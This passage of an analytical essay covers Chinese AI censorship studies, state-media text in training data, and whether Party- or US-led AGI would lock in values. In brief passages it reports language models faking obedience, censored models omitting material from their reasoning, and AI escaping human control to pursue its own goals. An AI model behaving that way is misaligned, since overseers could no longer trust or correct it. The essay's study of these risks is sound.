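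The companies seem to have blocked more than that purpose requires. Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly classified 95 percent of the merely critical requests as involving no mobilisation. The developers evidently could have separated criticism from mobilisation more precisely. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company risks more by letting something through than by blocking too much. A government that allows some criticism learns which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing. Leaders who relied on models like these for advice might hear less bad news than they get from censored social media.

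The evidence from comparing countries is weaker than the evidence from comparing place names. Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models were especially strict about politics, relative to other harmful requests. The difference they found could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in every group, mostly tailored to each company's home audience.

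### False statements and official framing

Users who get a refusal can at least tell that the model is withholding something, which they can't tell from a false answer. In Pan and Xu's tests, between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors are probably ordinary mistakes by models trained on little text about a censored subject. Others, such as an answer about internet censorship that mentioned only the government's lawful management of a "clean space", are harder to explain that way.

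A model can also keep to an official account of events in subtler ways. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed politically sensitive photographs to nine models that can interpret images, and in some trials only named the subject in text. They recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's account. One such answer described a column of tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a "military parade". Across four generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, refusals became rarer overall while state-aligned framing increased.

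| Qwen generation | Answers with official framing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

The standard's limit on refusals might have encouraged this change, because a company that must make its model answer questions about China has to decide what the answers will be. Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the newer models were also larger and wrote much longer answers. Other AI models scored the answers. When these models flagged an answer, human experts usually agreed, but the models missed more than half of the answers the experts flagged, and the experts often disagreed among themselves. The overall gap between Chinese and foreign models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for an effect of language was much stronger. Every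 model, including the two foreign ones, used official framing more often when the question was in Chinese.

DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so comparing the two can show some of what the model leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals. But the reasoning often contained relevant material that was missing from the final answer, above all when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation.

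### Moral judgement outside politics

If Chinese developers were instilling a whole outlook, it should also appear in their models' answers to questions unrelated to Tiananmen. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two standard questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. In one questionnaire, the models rated statements such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". In the other, they judged how far actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified.

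All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This tilt was about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models on the questionnaire about divorce and euthanasia, but there was no reliable difference on the other questionnaire. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) reports a similar convergence on moral dilemmas, with both Chinese and Western models preferring truth to loyalty and the community to the individual. The paper attributes this to developers in both places training their models in similar ways.

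These questionnaires measure how close a model is to the Chinese public, not to the Party. A model could share typical American views on divorce and still repeat the Party's position on Taiwan. Chinese people also differ a good deal among themselves. On the loyalty questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

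*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Beijing institutions, suggests that Chinese and American models differ more on politics than on drugs or suicide. It built a collection of everyday moral rules based on the core socialist values. It then described situations to seven models and offered each a choice between acting on one of these rules, acting on a contrasting rule from an American collection, and an irrelevant option. On drugs and suicide, the Chinese and American models nearly always chose the Chinese rule. On politics, the three Chinese models chose it 80 to 86 percent of the time and the four American models only 25 to 47 percent. The test had 170 situations in total, so the political part was small, but the result fits the other evidence that Chinese developers have changed their models' behaviour most where the Party's authority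 is at stake.

### State media inside foreign models

The Party can also influence models that it does not regulate, because developers everywhere train on internet text and Chinese state media publish a great deal of it for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched a large public collection of training text for passages from articles that the Party's propaganda department had scripted or its study app had distributed. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

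To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on the scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, it answered questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

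Waight and colleagues then asked commercial American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time. Across 37 other countries, models' answers also tended to be more favourable to governments that control the press when the answers were in the local language. Fortune (2026) points out that none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintended, but warn that governments now have a reason to seek it.

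### Does a censored model share the Party's aims?

A model can avoid discussing Tiananmen without having the Party's goal of making China the world's strongest country. To hold the Party's goals, it would have to pursue them in situations its developers had not anticipated and when nobody was checking. Researchers could test this by, for example, putting a model in charge of a simulated provincial budget and seeing whether it cut funding for clinics to increase national power without being told to. The tests described above mostly examine what models say or decline to say, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do with power.

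Much of what the models do show looks shallow. The same model will help with a petition or refuse, depending on which city is named, and it can refuse to help write criticism that it recognises as harmless. But developers sometimes build the censorship into the model itself, as they did with DeepSeek R1, so a user can't simply switch off a separate filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, cites earlier research in which DeepSeek R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers.

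People who have a copy of a model can retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Party censors. Waight and colleagues shifted an American model toward the Party's views by training it on a few thousand news articles. These cases suggest that a model's next owner can change the political values that current methods instill in it. This gives little protection to people who use a model only through an app, however, and if the Party controlled the most powerful AI, it would have no obligation to let others copy it.

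The retraining results also support the more worrying view that the system for giving AI official values already exists and works fairly well. China legally requires companies to instil the values, examines whether they have done so and has a regulator that can shut down those that fail. It also has increasingly detailed training material. Wu and colleagues divided the twelve core values into 50 narrower ones and collected 257,609 rules under them from People's Daily, Chinese question-and-answer sites and two English-language collections. Forty people checked a sample of 36,000 rules. Training on material made from the rules raised scores on a Chinese test of moral reasoning more than training on only the names of the values did. The extra gain was 3 percentage points for a Qwen model and almost 13 for Meta's Llama.

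Scoring better on a moral exam is far from being loyal to a political programme, and much of the collection concerns ordinary decency. But the same method would work with other rules. A government that wanted its AI agents to put the Party's leadership first could write that into the training material and the exam, then test the agents' actions as well as their answers. No government or company has established whether this training would still work in a system much more capable than those testing it.

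If it did hold, AI models would be far more uniform than people. The new textbooks persuaded perhaps one student in twelve on a typical question, and the Party's own members still disagree about pluralism. A company can give millions of copies of a model the same training, and can replace them all within weeks when the doctrine changes. Leaders could therefore revise the official values faster than any of their predecessors. But if those models took over the work of officials and teachers, the Party would have far fewer people inside it with private doubts, and such people helped bring about the changes of 1978.

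## Would a Party-led order allow values to change? The arguments

Officials' private doubts are only one thing that has kept governments from making their values permanent. Rulers die, and their heirs quarrel with each other or disagree with their predecessors. Soldiers refuse orders. Foreign powers invade, or do so much better that people at home want to copy them. The Party could keep its values in place after AGI only if AI removed most of these obstacles at once.

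### How AI could fix a set of values

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could let an institution lock in its goals. They think the institution could preserve a detailed statement of those goals without losing any information, and have AI systems pursue them competently. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could also defend itself for millions of years. They argue that this is possible but don't claim that it is likely.

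Preserving the goals is the easy part. Institutions drift from their founders' intentions because people die and later readers reinterpret the texts. A computer can keep several copies of a file, compare them and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking up a particular error in a year, the chance that a majority of three copies have it is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. An institution could use the same method to preserve an AI that understood the goals, and consult a fresh copy of it whenever a new case came up.

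Copying the goals protects them from accidents but not from someone with the authority to edit every copy, such as a general secretary. Copying would therefore lock in the Party's doctrine only if the leadership wanted to bind itself or its successors.

Automated soldiers and officials could enforce the goals, since they would not desert a ruler as people do. Foreign rivals are a harder problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how a small lead over them might grow. If growth keeps speeding up, a fixed head start becomes an ever larger advantage. In their example, an economy's size at time *t* is *e* to the power *t*², and one country is one period ahead of another. The leader's economy is then *e* to the power 2*t* + 1 times as large as the follower's, or about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. The leader could also occupy the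 best sites for solar power, or claim resources in space, before anyone else.

A larger economy doesn't guarantee control of the world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how dangerous ideologies might survive into an age of advanced AI, points out that nuclear weapons already let weak states resist strong ones. It cites a forecasting community that put the chance of several powers sharing transformative AI at 74 percent. If several powers did share it, the Party might keep values from changing in China while they continued to change in other societies.

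Past dictatorships were most vulnerable during succession. The same essay suggests that life extension, or a working computer copy of a ruler's brain, could let one person rule indefinitely. It would be simpler to have loyal machines carry out a dead ruler's instructions. Without one of these methods, each new leader could change course, as Deng did after Mao.

### The Hundred Schools, the Qin and the Han

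MacAskill takes his main historical example of lock-in from China. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compares a society to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. China's values were still open to change during the Hundred Schools of Thought, roughly the sixth to the third century BC, when rival philosophies competed for the attention of rulers. The Confucians emphasised virtue and duty, and the Legalists wanted strict laws and a strong state. According to *What is value lock-in?*, a short introduction to the idea, the Mohists thought people should care about others as much as about themselves and do whatever benefited the most people.

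In 221 BC the state of Qin, whose rulers favoured Legalism, conquered the rest of China and suppressed the competing schools. Its dynasty fell 15 years later. The Han dynasty that followed made Confucianism the official philosophy, and later dynasties upheld it until 1912. Mao's government suppressed Confucianism, but it is now reviving. MacAskill believes the whole world is in a period like that of the Hundred Schools, and that advanced AI could end it.

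The example supports only part of MacAskill's claim. It shows that one philosophy can keep its official position for about two thousand years without computers. But the most determined attempt to impose a set of values, by the Qin, failed within a generation. And more than a thousand years after the Han adopted Confucianism, Song dynasty thinkers reworked it in response to Buddhism. MacAskill acknowledges that change was still possible then, though much harder than before.

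Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill overlooks why the debate was so open. Historians also call the period the Warring States, because China had many governments and no emperor who could silence a philosopher everywhere. Schliesser concludes that anyone who fears rigid values should worry more about empires and the institutions that prevent them than about technology, since writing greatly increased the variety of ideas in the world. Schliesser also thinks that *AGI and Lock-In* assumes something close to world peace, because in its scenario most of the great powers agree to set up a single institution.

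That last objection is weaker against a single country with a very long lead, which wouldn't need the others' agreement. Unlike writing, AI could also carry out arrests. The fall of the Qin is poor evidence that coercion can fix values in place, but it illustrates what AI would change. After the First Emperor died in 210 BC, courtiers schemed to put a weak son on the throne, and conscripts rebelled the following year. A dynasty with obedient machines would have had no conscripts to rebel, and it might have been able to enforce the emperor's own choice of heir.

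### If machines did all the work and nobody could threaten the Party

The Party could lock in its present goals only if they still meant something. Suppose that by 2045 AI does all the necessary work in China, from growing food to running ministries, and no foreign state or domestic group can threaten the Party.

| Stated goal | What becomes of it | Guidance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Met many times over, then emptied of meaning | Produce more, without a purpose or a stopping point |
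| Employment | Emptied of meaning | None, unless leaders value work for its own sake |
| Common prosperity | Affordable, but not automatic | Share widely, by an unspecified amount |
| Principal contradiction | Partly resolved | Meet the needs that goods can't satisfy |
| Primary stage of socialism | Left undefined | None; the leadership decides when it ends |
| National rejuvenation | Wealth and strength met; Taiwan possibly not | Unify the country and stay ahead of others |
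| Party leadership | Met | Keep governing |
| Communism | Abundance met; the rest undefined | Distribute by need |

Employment is the clearest example of how a goal can lose its meaning. The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are either working or looking. If nobody works, the rate is 100 percent as long as anyone is looking, and undefined if nobody is. "Distribution according to work" would entitle nobody to anything in a country where nobody works. Xi's belief that a happy life comes from hard work could still survive, and leaders who shared it might give people tasks that machines could do better.

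Growth would become hard to measure. GDP values most goods at market prices, so it could fall as AI made goods nearly free, even while people had more of them. Leaders who still wanted growth would have to measure something else, such as energy or computing power.

Common prosperity would still clearly rule out a China in which a few officials owned the machines and everyone else went hungry. It is less clear about a China in which the poorest people had ten times their current wealth and the best-connected had ten thousand times theirs. Everyone would be prosperous, but the wealth ratio between the two groups would have grown a thousandfold. Xi's "appropriate range" for such gaps doesn't settle whether that would be acceptable.

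The principal contradiction offers the best opening for new values. Since 2017 the Party has included democracy, fairness and the rule of law among the needs of a better life, and machines can't manufacture those. With backward production gone, theorists would have to describe the main problem differently. They could choose the conflict between people's wish for a say and the concentration of control over AI, which would call for political reform, or the conflict between idleness and socialist morality, which would call for more discipline. Party doctrine has no rule for choosing between these, so the leadership would decide.

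The primary stage would pose a similar problem. By 2045 China would be rich, but under the official timetable the stage would not yet be due to end. Leaders who kept to the timetable would be defending markets and unequal incomes by citing poverty that no longer existed. If they declared the stage over, they would have to say what came next, which no official text does.

Abundance from AGI would bring communism closer in one respect, since Marx made abundance a condition of its higher phase. But "to each according to his needs" requires someone to decide what people need, and the Party has no procedure for handing that decision to the public.

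Abundance would affect the goals about power least. In 2045 it would be as easy as it is now to check whether Beijing governs Taiwan, whether China ranks first and whether the Party rules. The goals about welfare would need much more interpretation. A leader could still give welfare priority, since a goal can be clear without being important. But an official or an AI that wanted unambiguous instructions would find that most of them concern power. Because so much of the rest would be vague, the leadership could adopt very different values without formally giving up any of the old ones. Nobody outside the leadership would have the right to propose different values.

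### Would a secure Party relax?

Optimists expect that the Party would stop repressing people if it no longer feared losing power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, for example, attributes the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang to Xi's fear of revolt, and argues that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI. If small drones could stop an attack as it began, the police would also have less reason to look for dangerous opinions beforehand. Chinese models will help with a petition in Canada but not in China, which fits the idea that the Party censors mainly to protect itself.

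Sharing wealth would also become easier, and leaders would not need to be especially generous to do it. China's output is now roughly 100,000 yuan per person a year. If output grew a hundredfold, the government could give every citizen 500,000 yuan a year with 5 percent of that output.

Critics of this argument doubt that fear is the only motive for repression, since few authoritarian governments have relaxed much merely because they felt secure. AI would also make repression cheaper. A leadership with a mild preference for conformity might not employ a million censors to get it, but might let software do the job. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a forum essay of June 2026, suggested that AI might enforce loyalty to the Party better than people can.

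Treating people kindly and controlling them would therefore both take few resources, so leaders' preferences that are too weak to affect policy today could decide how everyone lived. Neither side has good evidence about those preferences, because no Chinese leader has ever been secure enough to reveal them.

Even if the Party relaxed censorship, it might not allow its values to change. People could criticise its aims freely in conversation and in the press while the leadership ignored the criticism. They would be much better off than they are now, and some would value the freedom for its own sake. But reflection about values requires that objections can sometimes change those values.

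### Could the Party discover that it was wrong?

A more pessimistic argument grants that people under the Party might live well. It has three premises:

- The best possible future is probably very different from anything that a present-day ideology recommends.
- People find out about such possibilities through open argument, including argument against those in power.
- A Leninist party claims the final say on what is true and forbids that kind of argument about its basic aims.

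It follows that a world led by the Party would probably miss most of the good it could have achieved. Supporters of this argument point to the history of moral progress. Concern for peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals grew over centuries, and usually began with people whom the authorities at the time considered wrong or absurd.

How much this matters depends on how much better the best future would be. Suppose a comfortable but closed society is worth 1 unit, and an open society is equally comfortable but has a one-in-ten chance of finding something better. If the better future is worth 100 units, the open society is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 on average. If it is worth only 2 units, the open society is worth 1.1. Someone who thinks that health, comfort and freedom from suffering are most of what matters will therefore see little difference between the two societies. The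 calculation leaves out the chance that debate would lead an open society to something worse.

Some versions of the argument wrongly treat moral discovery as a Western speciality. The Mohists defended impartial concern for everyone more than two thousand years ago, and the Party took its Marxism from Europe. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage and has an open political system, so Chinese culture can't be the obstacle. These examples don't answer the argument against the Party, which concerns its monopoly on truth.

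A better reply is that leaders could examine their values in private with the help of very capable AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how dogmatic regimes allowed free inquiry in fields where they needed results, as the Soviet Union did in weapons research. The Party could do the same for ethics. But engineers have to admit a mistake when their rocket explodes on the launch pad, and nothing comparable would force a ruler to admit that his aims were bad. According to the essay, more knowledge also probably wouldn't change a true fanatic, who may care more about having his beliefs confirmed than about the truth.

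The paper defines fanatics by absolute certainty, hatred of an evil "them" and a willingness to use any means, and it doesn't include today's Party. It argues that pragmatic technocracy replaced Mao's fanaticism, although the Party still enforces ideological conformity. It guesses that only 5 to 25 percent of members are true believers, and cites a Pew analysis in which 40 percent of members believed in feng shui, which fits poorly with Marxist materialism. Careerists might accept new values more readily than believers would, but they would also have less reason to propose any.

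According to research the essay cites, around 20 percent of people in Western societies do not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. A free society gives these people a voice too, so open argument offers a chance of moral discovery but does not guarantee it.

### A survey on eternal punishment

Western societies also have moral traditions that could be dangerous if held by someone with advanced AI. Christianity and Islam both have a doctrine of hell, while most people in China are atheist or agnostic. If belief in everlasting punishment led people to want to create it with AI, that would count in favour of a future led by China.

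*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers asked whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people forever. They also asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserved to suffer it forever. They counted people as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with creating hell, chose "Forever" for the duration and gave a share of at least 1 percent.

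By this measure, between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted hell to be created, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Answers to two similar questions, about wanting or building a system that would make people who deserve it suffer forever, followed roughly the same pattern. China is in the higher group, although its lack of religion would suggest the opposite.

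These figures come from only 1,084 people, because the researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the sample. They kept only people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a plausible age. They also removed people as too inconsistent if their estimates of the share of humanity that deserved extremely happy lives and the share that deserved endless pain added up to more than 110 percent. A stricter filter left 748 people and gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

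The comparison between countries is the weakest part. The researchers recruited the main British and American samples through one online platform and the Chinese, Turkish, Pakistani and Saudi samples through another, so part of the gap may reflect who uses each platform. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample passed the filters. On the question about hell alone, more than half of the respondents in those four countries agreed, compared with about a fifth in Britain and America. Many of those who agreed contradicted themselves on the other questions, which suggests that they were clicking quickly or only meant to express disapproval of evil people. The countries averaged about 180 usable answers each. Even in a random sample, that would give a figure of 20 percent a margin of error of about plus or minus six points.

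The survey undermines the idea that a secular country must be safer in this respect, but it is weak evidence about the Party, whose leaders did not take part and don't need to follow public opinion. The researchers also didn't test whether people would keep these views after hearing objections, which matters most for a society that reflects on its values.

### Why an American-led outcome needs its own defence

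Many people want the United States to control AGI because they worry about the Party. Their worry justifies American control only if an American-led order would do better, and *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks for an argument that it would.

The debate often conflates different claims. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* distinguishes the claim that Chinese control would make the far future less valuable from the claim that a Chinese lead would make AI more likely to escape human control altogether. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes several things that "losing" to China might mean. Beijing might overthrow Western governments, though Panickssery sees little reason to expect this. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system. Or it might only make itself safe from being overthrown by the West, in which case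 the Party's values would last in China but Americans would keep their own.

The most persuasive argument for an American lead is that American institutions would leave more room for values to change. Whoever controls AGI will be tempted to make their own values permanent. In the United States, courts, elections, a free press and independent organisations might stop them, while China has nothing outside the Party that could. One contributor to the thread added that American AI learns from a large body of writing that praises rights and equality, including criticism of the country for failing to live up to them.

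The reply is that these institutions may not survive AGI either. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that leaders already in office, or people inside the companies that build automated armies, could use those armies to seize power in a democracy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says this danger may be most acute in the United States, because a few companies there have the most advanced systems. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* asked why people assume that "democracy" would control an American AGI, when whoever was in power at the time might control it instead.

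This weakens the argument without refuting it. A country with courts and elections at least has institutions that a would-be dictator must defeat, and its citizens can organise against him before he has finished. But the advantage depends on whether those institutions can restrain people who control AGI, and their past record is not enough to show that. The advantage also means less to foreigners, such as the original poster, who could not vote in either country.

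Another contributor pointed out that people rarely get to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. More often, they can affect whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. In that case, the important question is what each government could make permanent during the gap.

### The ruler's character

If doctrine is as vague after full automation as the 2045 case suggests, the person interpreting it might matter more than the text. The Party's history supports this. Zhao Ziyang and Xi both served as general secretary of a party committed to the Four Cardinal Principles, yet Zhao tried to separate the Party from daily government and Xi did the opposite. AGI would strengthen this effect, because a ruler who didn't need officials' cooperation would not need to compromise with them.

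*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns particularly about rulers with traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which it attributes to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A cruel person in charge of an obedient AI could do terrible harm under almost any official philosophy. In the survey, people who scored higher for sadism were somewhat more likely to want hell created (a correlation of 0.25).

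A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* proposed judging leaders roughly by whether they had a humanist outlook and were neither psychopaths nor destructive fools. The contributor called Xi "a mixed bag" and thought he sincerely believed in dignity and better lives for ordinary people, but was strangely unconcerned about their daily hardships and too ready to ban entertainment he considered decadent.

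But parties choose their leaders partly by doctrine. A member who openly doubted the Party's right to rule would never reach the Politburo, however kind he was. People also change once they have power, and outsiders judge a Chinese leader's character mostly from speeches that others helped to write. So a leader's character may well be decisive but still of little use for prediction, especially since Xi is 73 and nobody knows who will succeed him.

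### Whom would the machines obey?

All these arguments depend on AI doing what the Party wants. If nobody can make very capable AI reliably loyal, a permanent order under the Party or anyone else might be impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that there is no widely accepted method for aligning or controlling such systems, and that language models have already faked obedience in some experiments.

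Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is escaping legal control everywhere. Laws work on people and companies, which can form intentions and fear punishment. A system that learns and acts by itself does neither, so its behaviour falls outside the law's categories rather than being illegal. Veitch considers authoritarian states just as vulnerable as democracies, much as strict rule can't stop polluted air from crossing a border.

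The comparison gives too little weight to an authoritarian state's ability to act without relying on courts. The Party could cut the power to a data centre without first working out who was liable. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that a government obsessed with keeping power might act sooner than Washington against an AI that threatened to take it. The essay cites Beijing's refusal of some advanced American chips, and court rulings against replacing workers with AI, as evidence that Beijing will accept slower progress for other ends. The essay also notes that officials in such systems hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl. An engineer who noticed something wrong could safely report it only to superiors, who might not want to hear it.

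If AI did escape control, the Party's values would not govern the future, but that would not give people a chance to reflect on their values. The AI might pursue fixed goals of its own.

If the machines stayed loyal, someone would still have to decide what they were loyal to. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes three possibilities for any AI, and each would affect the Party's values differently. Machines that followed the general secretary's current instructions would let official values change whenever he changed his mind, and only then. Machines that followed a written text, such as the Party constitution, would bind him too, but they would need a rule for whether to accept an amendment he had forced through a congress. Machines that pursued what the leaders would want if they knew more and had thought longer would build some reflection into the system, but the leaders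 would have to agree in advance to let the machines tell them they were wrong.
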